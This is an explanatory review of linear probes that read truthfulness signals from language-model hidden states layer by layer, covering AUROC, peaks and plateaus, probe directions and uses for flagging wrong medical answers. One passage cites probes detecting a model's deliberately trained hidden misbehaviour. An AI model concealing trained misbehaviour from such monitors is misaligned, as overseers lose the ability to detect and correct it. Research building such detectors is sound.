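# Whether truthfulness signals are spread across the layers of language models, and what this means for detecting wrong answers in medicine and other high-stakes fields

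## What a probe reads inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Chatbots write by repeating this step, adding one small piece of text at a time. They state correct and incorrect claims in much the same confident tone, so readers can't easily spot errors from the wording alone. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of error in the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Simple classifiers applied to these numbers can often distinguish true statements from false ones, and right answers from wrong ones, with accuracy well above chance. A truthfulness signal is any information in the activations that predicts whether a statement or answer is correct.

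A language model computes its activations in a series of steps called layers, and most detectors read only one layer. Reading several would catch more errors if different layers hold different parts of the signal, but would gain nothing if every layer repeats the same information. This matters in fields such as medicine, where a wrong answer can injure someone and labelled examples for training a detector are scarce because only an expert can say which answers are wrong. Reading activations requires access to the model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from models whose weights anyone can download, many of them small by current standards.

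### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through the model's layers, which are numbered from input to output. A layer's depth is its position in that order. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which recurs in this literature, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each.

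In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, a layer does not replace the hidden state. It computes an update and adds it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

Here h(l) is the hidden state after layer l, and f is the computation of the next layer, which differs from layer to layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, split f into two parts. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a small network then transforms each token's vector separately, a step that often supplies recalled facts. (Both they and the formula above leave out a rescaling of the vector at each layer.) Applying the rule over and over gives

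h(l) = h(0) + the sum of all updates up to layer l,

where h(0) is the vector for the token before any layer has acted on it.

This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel through which layers communicate, with each layer reading from it and writing back to it. Whatever a layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. Space in the stream is scarce compared with the amount of computation that feeds it, and the paper reports hints that some components clear out what earlier layers wrote.

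In these models, a token cannot attend to the tokens after it, so the last token of a sentence is the first whose hidden state can contain information about the whole sentence. Most truth detectors use the hidden state of the last token or one close to it.

### Linear probes

A probe is a classifier that takes hidden states as input while the language model itself stays fixed. A linear probe is the simplest kind. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

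s = w·h + b

The weights w form a vector with the same number of entries as h, so they also define a direction in hidden-state space. When the labels are "true" and "false", w is the truth direction at that layer, pointing from the false examples towards the true ones. Most studies find w in one of two ways.

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and chooses w and b so as to minimise

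−(1/n) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

over n labelled examples, with y = 1 for a true example and y = 0 for a false one. The first term punishes confident mistakes. The second, known as L2 regularisation, punishes large weights, and λ sets how heavily. It is there because a hidden state has thousands of numbers and a labelled dataset often has fewer examples than that; with so much freedom, some set of weights will nearly always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, had roughly 1,300 to 2,600 training answers for hidden states of 2,560 numbers. They offered their probes four strengths of regularisation, and validation data picked the strongest for all fourteen probes that read the full hidden state.

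The difference-of-means probe needs no fitting at all. It takes the average hidden state of the true examples and subtracts the average of the false ones:

w = μ(true) − μ(false)

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) makes a geometric argument for using the difference of means. Suppose truth varies along one direction and an unrelated feature, such as topic, varies along another that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression tilts its weights away from the topic direction because that separates the training examples more cleanly. The difference of means does not tilt, because the topic averages out. The tilted direction may classify similar data better, and multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix applies the same correction. But the untilted direction looks like a better guess at how the model represents truth.

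Their experiments support this for some models. They added each probe's direction to the hidden states of false statements and measured how far the model's output moved towards its output for true statements, where 0 means no movement and 1 means the full distance. In LLaMA-2-13B, with probes trained on sentences about cities, difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55. The choice of probe may matter less for detection alone. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, found that on medical questions a difference-of-means probe performed as well as their regularised logistic regression, and that a small neural network added no meaningful gain.

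A successful probe shows that information is present in a hidden state, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that a hidden state can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and that a probe may have learned to detect something that merely correlates with truth in the training examples.

### How truth probing began

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) shaped much of the field with *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They reasoned that a model needs some internal trace of whether its last statement was true in order to predict well what comes next. After writing "The sun orbits the Earth", it should predict a correction, perhaps a remark that people used to believe this; after "The Earth orbits the sun", it should predict something about the other planets. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings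 in Language Models*, later reproduced a version of this in a one-layer toy transformer, trained on text in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true ones, and false alongside false. The network first memorised individual facts and then, over a much longer stretch of training, learned to separate true from false along a linear direction, which improved its predictions.

Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics and fed them to two models with 32 layers each. Their classifier was a small neural network rather than a linear probe, and they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. They tried it on five layers between the middle and the end of each model. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for Meta's OPT-6.7b (layer 20) and 83% for LLaMA2-7b (layer 16), compared with 50% for guessing. When they shuffled the labels to check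 for overfitting, training accuracy on OPT-6.7b fell from 86% to 63%, so the classifier could not simply memorise its examples.

Azaria and Mitchell also tested 245 statements that OPT-6.7b had written. Layer 28 did best on these, and layer 20 fell behind. They called the shift "somewhat perplexing" and offered no explanation. They listed combining several layers as future work, so the question of whether to use one layer or several dates from the method's introduction.

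Critics soon found that such classifiers could fail after simple changes, such as inserting the word "not", which raised the suspicion that they had picked up something other than truth. In response, Marks and Tegmark built deliberately simple datasets of templated sentences about cities, number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary, along with negated versions of some of them. Negation helps to separate truth from plausibility. Given "The city of Paris is not in", a model rates "France" as the most likely country to come next, which makes the sentence false. Across the negated city sentences, the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a sentence had a correlation of −0.63 with its truth. Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text scored below chance on some of these datasets, while in the larger models, truth probes trained on one topic worked well on others. Marks and Tegmark deliberately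 kept their scope narrow. They excluded question answering from their definition of truth, and because they used simple, uncontroversial statements, they could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

### AUROC, the usual measure

Most later studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. For an error detector, this is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. (Reversing the sign of a truth probe's score turns the probe into an error detector.) Suppose three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three right answers score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives nine pairs. The wrong answer has the higher score in all but two of them, where 0.6 and 0.4 are paired with 0.7, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is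 perfect. A value near 0 means that the detector separates the two groups well but gives the higher scores to the right answers.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no cut-off between "suspect" and "fine". When Azaria and Mitchell tested their layer-28 classifier on statements that OPT-6.7b wrote, it had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 64%, because at the standard cut-off of 0.5 it passed too many statements as true. When they used part of the data to set a stricter cut-off, accuracy rose to 71%. Because AUROC ignores the size of the scores, a high AUROC also does not show that the scores are calibrated, for example that a statement scored 0.9 has a 90% chance of being true.

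AUROC also does not reflect how common errors are, and it becomes unstable when they are rare. Across the nine medical question collections in Jafar and colleagues' study, between 6% and 72% of answers were wrong, and in two collections only 8 of 130 test answers were wrong. With eight wrong answers, each contributes an eighth of the AUROC, so moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the figure by 0.125, more than many of the differences between methods that studies report.

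### Three detection tasks

Papers on "hallucination detection" or "truth probes" often treat three different tasks as one. The question of which vitamin a patient with scurvy lacks illustrates the differences.

In the paired-example setting, a dataset supplies the answer. The model receives the question with either "vitamin C" or "vitamin D", and the probe predicts which version the model received. Marks and Tegmark's statements fit this setting, as does the medical benchmark of Mishra and colleagues. Mishra and colleagues paired each of 500 examination questions with its correct answer and with one wrong option, then asked the model whether the answer was medically correct. The probe read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before any reply. This setting needs no extra labelling, but an examiner wrote the wrong answers, and the model might never have produced them.

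In the generated-answer setting, the model writes an answer and the probe then predicts whether it is correct. This setting is closest to what a user of a finished system would want, but it takes more work to study because someone has to grade each answer. Azaria and Mitchell used three human judges. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, avoided human grading by choosing tasks in which a program can match the answer against a key. They read the hidden state at the second-last token, after the model had processed the answer.

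Predicting a wrong answer before the model starts writing is harder. The probe uses only the hidden state at the end of the question. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) calls this point position 0 and numbers the points during the answer 1 to 4. With a prediction at position 0, a system could fetch documents or call a human before it answers. For Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, Jafar and colleagues obtained an average AUROC of 0.62 on medical questions from the same collection as the training data, and 0.56 on questions from other collections.

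These tasks differ in what a detector can exploit. When every question appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, a score based only on the question, such as its difficulty, would be the same for both versions and have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. To do better, the probe must respond to the answer. A probe applied before the model writes its answer may detect mostly the question's difficulty or the model's familiarity with its subject. A probe applied to a finished answer can use these clues as well as the answer itself. A result from one task is therefore weak evidence about another, including about which layer to use, as Azaria and Mitchell's shift from layer 20 to layer 28 suggests. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) similarly distinguishes the truth of what a model reads from the correctness of what it writes, and limits its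 findings to the former.

### Four meanings of "spread across layers"

The claim that truthfulness signals are spread across layers can mean at least four logically separate things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The weakest meaning is that the signal is readable at many depths. To test it, one trains a separate probe at each layer and compares their AUROCs on fresh examples. Mishra and colleagues did this at every second layer of four models, and typically found eight layers whose results overlapped statistically with the best one. The residual stream makes such a finding unsurprising. If one keeps the weights w from layer l and applies them one layer later, the update rule gives

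w·h(l+1) = w·h(l) + w·f(h(l)).

The probe's score after the next layer is its current score plus whatever that layer adds along w. If that addition is small, the ranking stays nearly the same. A signal computed by a single layer could therefore remain readable in every later layer, so high AUROCs across many layers do not show that more than one layer contributed to the signal.

A stronger meaning is that layers hold complementary information, meaning that probes at different depths make different mistakes, so combining them catches more errors than any one probe does. Equal AUROCs don't show whether two layers make different mistakes. In the invented scores below, two layers each order seven of the nine pairs correctly. Layer A is the example from above. Layer B gets different pairs wrong, and the plain average of the two layers' scores orders all nine correctly.

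| Answer | Layer A | Layer B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Wrong 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Wrong 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Right 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Right 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Right 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Pairs in correct order | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

If layer B had repeated layer A's scores, the average would have stayed at seven. Showing that layers hold complementary information requires a direct comparison, such as one between the best single layer and the depth mean, the average of the probe scores from all layers.

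A single-layer probe's score depends heavily on how the layer was chosen. The oracle layer is the one that scores best when all layers are compared on the evaluation data itself. A user could not know it in advance, so its score overstates how well the single-layer approach would work in practice. Mishra and colleagues report an oracle-layer score for their main comparison of writing styles, whereas Mrykhin and Malykh choose the layer for their linear probe using separate validation data. The two figures are therefore not equivalent baselines for a method that reads many layers.

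"Spread" can also mean that the truth direction differs by depth. Researchers can test this by computing the cosine between the weight vectors of probes at two layers, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, or by checking whether probes from different depths generalise differently. Poulis and colleagues found a clear difference in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards, but on negated sentences the probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false statements above true ones. The same training produced a direction that worked for both kinds of sentence only in the middle layers. A change of direction does not by itself imply that the layers hold complementary information, since a model can re-encode the same fact in new coordinates. Low cosines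 also need a baseline, because with few training examples, two probes from the same layer may point in rather different directions just from being trained on different data.

Finally, the claim may be that the model uses the signal at several layers, which only an intervention can test. Researchers can erase the probe's direction w from the hidden state h, replacing h with h − (w·h/‖w‖²)w, and check whether the output changes. They can also swap in a hidden state from a different text, which is called patching. Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-2-13B judge whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true, and replaced its hidden states, one token and one layer at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Three groups of states affected the model's answer: one that probably encodes the city's name, one at the end of the statement, and one that directly encodes the model's reply. They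 interpreted the group at the end of the statement as encoding its truth value, and built their probes from those states.

Barez and colleagues note that an unchanged output after erasure does not prove that the model ignored the erased information, because the model may have used a second copy or another pathway. This matters here because erasing a signal at one layer can make it look unused when the model uses it in several places.

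A probe can work as a detector even if the model does not use the signal it reads. Barez and colleagues accept probes for detection on these grounds, citing linear probes that identified a model's hidden, deliberately trained misbehaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. However, a probe that reads something merely correlated with truth may fail on new material, where the correlation may not hold, and its AUROC on familiar examples does not show when this will happen.

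## Probe accuracy measured layer by layer

Most evidence on where truthfulness signals are readable comes from layer sweeps, in which researchers train a separate probe on each layer's hidden states for the same token and plot held-out AUROC against depth. The peak is the layer with the highest AUROC. The plateau is the run of layers that score nearly as well, either within a fixed margin of the peak or too close to it to separate statistically. Because models differ in layer count, papers often give depth as a percentage, so layer 16 of 32 is at 50%.

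Some sweeps include layer 0, a token's vector before any layer has acted on it. If accuracy is above chance there, the probe is partly picking up on the choice of words. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." The last token is the full stop in both, so the two hidden states at layer 0 are identical and the AUROC must be 0.5, which is chance. Without the full stop, the last token is part of the answer, and the AUROC at layer 0 averaged 0.534 across six models.

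The peak accuracy is usually slightly overstated, because the best of thirty noisy figures is often high partly by chance. To measure this, Vicidomini randomly swapped the "true" and "false" labels within 45 pairs of sentences and retested every layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. No layer should then do better than chance, yet the best layer's AUROC averaged 0.588. With the correct labels it was 0.938, so chance explains only a small part of the result. More data reduces the bias, so picking a layer is much riskier with only a few dozen labels than with hundreds. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 817 questions, and choosing the layer on separate folds of the data changed its results by 0.005 for one model and 0.026 for another.

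### Where the peaks fall

Cho and colleagues probed eleven models layer by layer on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, using right and wrong answers from the dataset. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, also used supplied answers, but first quantised the models to 4 bits, which lowers the precision of each weight to save memory. Vicidomini measured how well a single direction separated true from false versions of factual sentences.

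Two other groups probed answers that the models had generated. Mrykhin and Malykh used trivia questions, school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and medical examination questions (MedQA). In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) used trivia questions and added the word "True" or "False" after each answer. Their probe predicted whether the added word was right. They balanced the four combinations of right or wrong answer and "True" or "False", so the probe could not use the length or style of an answer to make its prediction.

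| Source | Models | Answers | Depth of peak | AUROC at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | 3 GPT-2 models, under 1 billion parameters | Supplied | 100% | 0.80–0.84 |
| Cho and colleagues | 8 models, 1–14 billion | Supplied | 46–75% | 0.91–0.97 |
| Aiersilan, three natural-language datasets | 3 quantised models, 7–8 billion | Supplied | 41–71% | 0.90–1.00 |
| Vicidomini | 14 models, up to about 3 billion | Supplied | 36–63% | 0.62–0.88 |
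| Bhandari and colleagues | 3 models, 2–3 billion | Generated | 50–56% | 0.69–0.76 |
| Mrykhin and Malykh, linear probe | 3 Qwen3 models, 0.6–32 billion | Generated | 68–89% (medians) | 0.51–0.82 |

Except in the old and small GPT-2 models, probes are rarely most accurate near the first or last layer. Accuracy usually rises through the early layers, flattens in the middle and dips slightly before the output. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes much the same pattern for a related property, whether a mathematics problem has a solution, in models of up to about 31 billion parameters.

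Aiersilan places the band of best layers in the second half of the network, but the detailed results are more mixed. On the three natural-language datasets, linear probes peaked at layers 13, 15 and 17 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and at layers 14, 16 and 18 of 32 in Mistral-7B. Four of these six peaks are at or before the midpoint. Only Qwen2.5-7B peaked clearly later, at layers 19 and 20 of 28.

These locations are also imprecise. Each test set had about 80 items, so an AUROC near 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03. Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed layer per model, such as layer 15 for Llama, would lower AUROC by at most 0.02 compared with using the best layer for each dataset, which is less than that standard error.

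The widest plateau in that study was on HaluEval, a question-answering dataset, where a small neural-network probe on Llama had an AUROC of about 0.998 from roughly layer 12 to layer 24. The HaluEval prompts included a passage containing the relevant facts, so the probe could succeed by detecting whether the answer agreed with the passage. This may be different from detecting whether the model recalls the fact unaided. On a set of very simple synthetic statements, the linear probe for Llama peaked at layer 32, the last layer, but the exact peak was arbitrary because several late layers had an AUROC of about 1.000.

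### What moves the peak

The kind of question matters. Mrykhin and Malykh report the best layer for each of their three datasets, taking the median over three sizes of Qwen3:

| When the probe reads the model | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 58% | 69% | 83% |
| After the answer | 68% | 69% | 89% |

The medical questions have the latest peak in both rows. However, each median is the middle of only three values, and the one for Qwen3-0.6B is mostly noise, because its linear probe was close to chance on MedQA after the answer (AUROC 0.514). The answer format may also contribute to the late peak, since the MedQA prompt required a single option letter with no explanation, while the mathematics prompt required step-by-step working. The late peak on MedQA is therefore weak evidence that medical knowledge is located in the later layers.

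Mrykhin and Malykh suggest counting layers from the output instead. When measured after the answer, the median best layer was 9, 11 and 7 layers from the end in the three models, a narrower spread than in the percentages. But the count ranges from 3 layers for MedQA to 15 for TriviaQA, so it doesn't give a rule that works across datasets either.

To separate the type of task from its subject matter, Poulis and colleagues built statements that need different amounts of computation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes for simple facts about cities became accurate in early layers, while probes for arithmetic became accurate much later. Statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, showed the same late pattern as arithmetic, though they draw on the same geographical knowledge as the simple facts. When the list had only two cities, so that comparing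 two facts was enough, the signal again appeared in early layers. The signal for arithmetic may appear later because a model cannot represent whether a sum is right until it has worked out the sum.

*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) found that the best layer for detecting unsupported text varied by task. Llama-2-13B summarised news articles, replied in conversations using a supplied fact, and described restaurants from a list of attributes. Annotators marked anything the source did not support. Probe performance generally peaked between layers 10 and 20 of 40 and then declined, but for news summaries it improved again from layer 30 and was best at layer 40. Statements that the source neither supported nor contradicted were easier to detect at every layer than outright contradictions, but both were generally easiest to detect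 between layers 10 and 20.

CH-Wang and colleagues also report that probes reached 95% of their peak performance as early as layer 4, but this figure can make the early signal look more complete than it is. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that contain an error with the share of errors flagged. F1 can be high by chance when errors are common. In the conversation task, 70% of responses contained an error, and random guessing at a well-chosen rate scored 0.79, compared with 0.93 for the best single layer. A probe at 95% of that peak would score 0.88, about two thirds of the way from guessing to the best result.

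The best layer may also depend on whether the model wrote the answer, though the evidence conflicts. Azaria and Mitchell's best layer was later for generated statements. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports AUROCs for predicting whether an answer is correct from layers at 40%, 60% and 80% of depth. They rose from 0.79 to 0.85 and then 0.88 in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.64 to 0.72 and then 0.74 in Gemma-2-2B, but stayed between 0.58 and 0.59 in Qwen2.5-3B. However, Bhandari and colleagues found a peak near the middle for the same Gemma model, with or without the added "True" or "False".

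The layer where accuracy peaked also depended partly on the probe. For Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, accuracy peaked at layer 14 with a small neural network, layer 16 with linear discriminant analysis (the difference of means corrected by the inverse covariance matrix), layer 20 with logistic regression, and layer 26 with the plain difference of means. All four probes used the same activations and labels. A simpler probe may need activations in which the model has already separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly. The sweep began at layer 10, so it cannot show how early the signal appeared.

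### Which tokens and which components carry the signal

A layer sweep compares probe accuracy across layers, but accuracy can vary more across positions in the text. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) probed every layer at many token positions while models wrote free-form answers. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the exact answer tokens are those that make up "Hartford", because changing them would change whether the answer is right.

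The signal was fairly strong just after the question, weakened as the model wrote, peaked at the exact answer tokens, and rose again towards the end without regaining that height. Middle to later layers usually worked best. Choosing the layer separately for each position on validation data, Orgad and colleagues obtained these AUROCs:

| Token that the probe reads | Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | Mistral-7B, maths | Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B, maths |
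|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last generated token | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Probing at the exact answer instead of the last token raised scores by between 0.02 and 0.18. Where the gain was large, a sweep at the last token would have understated how informative the whole model was. Probing at the exact answer requires locating it within the text, which Orgad and colleagues did with an additional prompt to a language model. A long medical reply with several claims may not contain a single answer to locate.

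Researchers can also divide each layer into its attention step and the small feed-forward network that follows it. Vicidomini recorded what each part added to the residual stream and measured how well a single direction in that update separated true from false sentences. At the peak layer, attention scored higher in all fourteen models, and in ten of them the lead was above 0.03, the study's threshold for a real difference.

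In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, the AUROC was 0.82 for the attention update, 0.77 for the feed-forward update and 0.69 for the full hidden state. An ordinary linear probe on the hidden state reached 0.83, so the information was still there. The hidden state also contains everything that earlier layers added, and a single direction captured the truth-related part less cleanly.

CH-Wang and colleagues found the opposite order, with probes slightly more accurate on feed-forward states than on attention states. They used a larger model, a different kind of error and probes that combined several tokens, so both results may be right for their own settings. It makes sense for attention states to do better when the probe is applied to a full stop, because that token has no facts of its own and attention must bring them in from the rest of the sentence. The information that attention adds at the full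 stop can therefore be a copy of something the model had already computed at the answer token.

### Does a plateau mean that many layers contribute?

The residual stream carries information forward, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also notes, so every later probe may be detecting what a single layer wrote. A wide plateau in probe accuracy therefore does not by itself show that many layers produce the signal together.

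An invented example shows how easily this produces a plateau. Suppose that layer 12 separates right from wrong answers along the truth direction by a gap of two standard deviations, and that no later layer writes anything related to truth. Each of the next ten layers only adds random variation along that direction, with a standard deviation one fifth of the original. If the scores follow a normal distribution with equal spread in both groups,

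AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where d is the gap in standard deviations and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Over the ten layers, d falls from 2 to 2/√(1 + 10 × 0.2²), or 1.69, and the AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.88. A sweep would show eleven good layers and a slight decline towards the output, although a single layer did all the work.

The rising part of a real curve is better evidence that several layers contribute. If AUROC climbs steadily from layer 5 to layer 14 by more than noise can explain, several layers have each made more of the information available to a linear probe. Vicidomini describes a smooth rise like this in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The shape is common for other properties too. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) cites an earlier finding that linear probes improve quickly in the first half of a model and only marginally in the second. The flat part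 remains ambiguous and can even hide a change in what the probes read. Probes on early layers of Llama, for example, were nearly perfect on plain sentences but ranked negated ones backwards.

Comparing the AUROCs of two layers cannot settle the matter, because a later layer may lose some information and gain some, and end up with the same score. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed a test that avoids this problem. Applied to an earlier layer l and a later layer m, it trains one probe on both hidden states joined end to end and another on the earlier state alone, padded with zeros, and takes the difference:

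gain = Perf([h(l); h(m)]) − Perf([h(l); 0])

Perf measures performance on held-out data. If layer m only carries forward what layer l held, the gain should be about zero. A positive gain means layer m makes information available that the same kind of probe could not get from layer l. Swapping the two layers in the comparison would test whether the later one has lost information.

Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to grammar and sentiment, not truthfulness, using the uncontextualised word vector as the earlier state. In ELMo, an older language model, ordinary probing suggested that the second contextual layer held less information about parts of speech than the first: 0.16 bits more than the word vector, compared with 0.20. After conditioning on the word vector, the figures were 0.20 bits for the second layer and 0.22 for the first. Most of the apparent loss was of information the word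 vector already supplied.

For truthfulness detectors, the main difficulty would be getting enough labeled data. Joining two hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives the probe 8,192 inputs, so with only a few hundred labels, it could show no gain simply because it had too little data to find the new information. Even a positive gain may not mean that the later layer added information, because that layer may have computed a form of the existing information that a linear probe can read.

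Another option is to probe a layer's update, h(m) − h(m−1), instead of its hidden state, to remove whatever the layer merely passed on. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) describes an earlier method by Damirchi and colleagues that uses these updates to judge correctness, but argues that they don't uniquely identify the underlying computation. A layer that only amplifies an existing truth signal would also have an update that a probe could read.

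Researchers could instead trace a late probe score back to its sources. In *DePass*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) split a hidden state into parts and carry each part forward through the remaining layers, holding the model's attention pattern and feed-forward activations fixed. The parts always add up to the original hidden state, so a linear probe's score divides exactly among them. They used this to find the input words that pushed a truth probe towards "untruthful". When they masked those words in misleading prompts, the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-chat on one dataset rose from 10% to 43%, compared with 26% for an earlier masking method. The same approach could divide a score at layer 24 among the layers that contributed to it. However, the division depends on the rule chosen for sharing out each feed-forward neuron's output.

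The most direct evidence so far comes from Vicidomini, who took nine models and removed either the attention updates or the feed-forward updates from the three layers after the peak, then fitted a new truth direction at the end of those layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, the AUROC was 0.785 before the three layers and 0.740 after them when the model ran normally. It was 0.847 after them without the feed-forward updates and 0.593 without the attention updates.

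Without feed-forward updates, AUROC ended 0.015 to 0.062 above its starting value in all nine models. The smaller gains are within sampling error, but the rise in every model suggests that attention after the peak adds readable signal while the feed-forward networks obscure some of it. This pattern does not fit the idea that the signal merely persists after the peak. The test covers only small models and a single direction per layer, and the attention steps may be copying a judgement from another token.

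Later layers can add to the truth signal without giving a detector new information. Vicidomini also gave classifiers readings from the full depth of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and in three tests their AUROC differed from that of the best single layer by −0.015, +0.015 and +0.019. CH-Wang and colleagues likewise found only a small, statistically insignificant gain from combining layers, and no evidence that probes at different depths detect different kinds of error.

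## Whether different layers carry the same signal

Probes at two layers can be equally accurate but detect different signals. For example, one may detect whether a statement is true, and the other whether the model is about to answer "True". These signals agree on most test items, so AUROC alone can't distinguish them. Researchers have therefore compared the probes' directions, tested the probes under conditions where the model's answer doesn't match the truth, and altered hidden states to see whether the model's answers change.

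### Comparing directions

The usual comparison is the cosine between two weight vectors:

cos(w₁, w₂) = w₁·w₂ / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖)

A cosine of −1 means the vectors point in opposite directions. The cosine between two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions is usually very close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.016. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore far above chance, although the directions are still about 78 degrees apart.

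Comparing directions from different layers makes sense only if a direction means roughly the same thing in each. There is some reason to expect this, because every layer adds to the same vector, the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by moving the outputs of individual neurons, the units inside the feed-forward networks, to other layers. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

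Sampling noise is a more serious problem. Suppose that each of the d numbers in a hidden state varies independently with standard deviation σ, and that the true averages of the two classes lie a distance δ apart. If one trains two difference-of-means probes at the same layer, on separate samples with n examples per class, their cosine will be about

δ² / (δ² + 2dσ²/n).

With d = 4,096, σ = 1, δ = 4 and n = 100, this gives a cosine of 0.16, although both probes estimate the same direction and each has an AUROC of about 0.87. With 1,000 examples per class, the cosine rises to 0.66. Real hidden states vary mostly along far fewer directions than this example assumes, so the cosine usually falls less. Training two probes at the same layer, each on half of the training data, and comparing them shows how much it falls. Training both layers' probes on the same examples instead makes the cosine too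 high, because the residual stream carries chance patterns in those examples to later layers.

The cosine also ignores how the data vary. If two weight vectors differ mainly along directions in which hidden states hardly vary, they give nearly the same scores even if their cosine is low. For a detector, correlating the two probes' scores on fresh examples, separately for right and wrong answers, is more informative. Another option is to train a probe at one layer or under one kind of prompt and test it on another without retraining. An AUROC near 0 in that test means that the probe ranks the new examples backwards.

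### Changes with depth, instructions and context

Poulis and colleagues computed cosines between the probes from every pair of layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For simple factual statements, probes from early layers pointed in different directions, and those from later layers were much more alike, with a sharp transition in the middle layers. The convergence was weaker for arithmetic and for statements that require counting cities. Probes on these harder statements were also less accurate, so noise may explain part of the difference.

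Poulis and colleagues also examined what the early probes were detecting. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) had described two truth directions, a general one that works for both plain and negated sentences and one that reverses when the sentence contains "not". Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 0.38 and the general one about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 0.33, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a stage of the computation rather than the whole model.

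This is good evidence that early and middle layers carry different signals, but the difference doesn't obviously help a detector. A probe that reverses on negated sentences adds errors to an average across layers. The method can learn to give that probe's layer little weight, but only if the training data include negated sentences.

Adding an instruction to the prompt also changes a probe's direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the probes for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those trained without the question, in early and middle layers. Differently worded instructions gave closely aligned directions, so the direction depended mainly on whether the prompt asked for a judgment. The two formats also ended in different tokens, but replacing the colon with a full stop gave consistent results. Probes trained without the question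 sometimes still worked on prompts that contained it, even when the cosine similarity was low. Arithmetic probes lost some accuracy on these prompts, while the probes for simple facts failed sharply at certain layers and worked at others.

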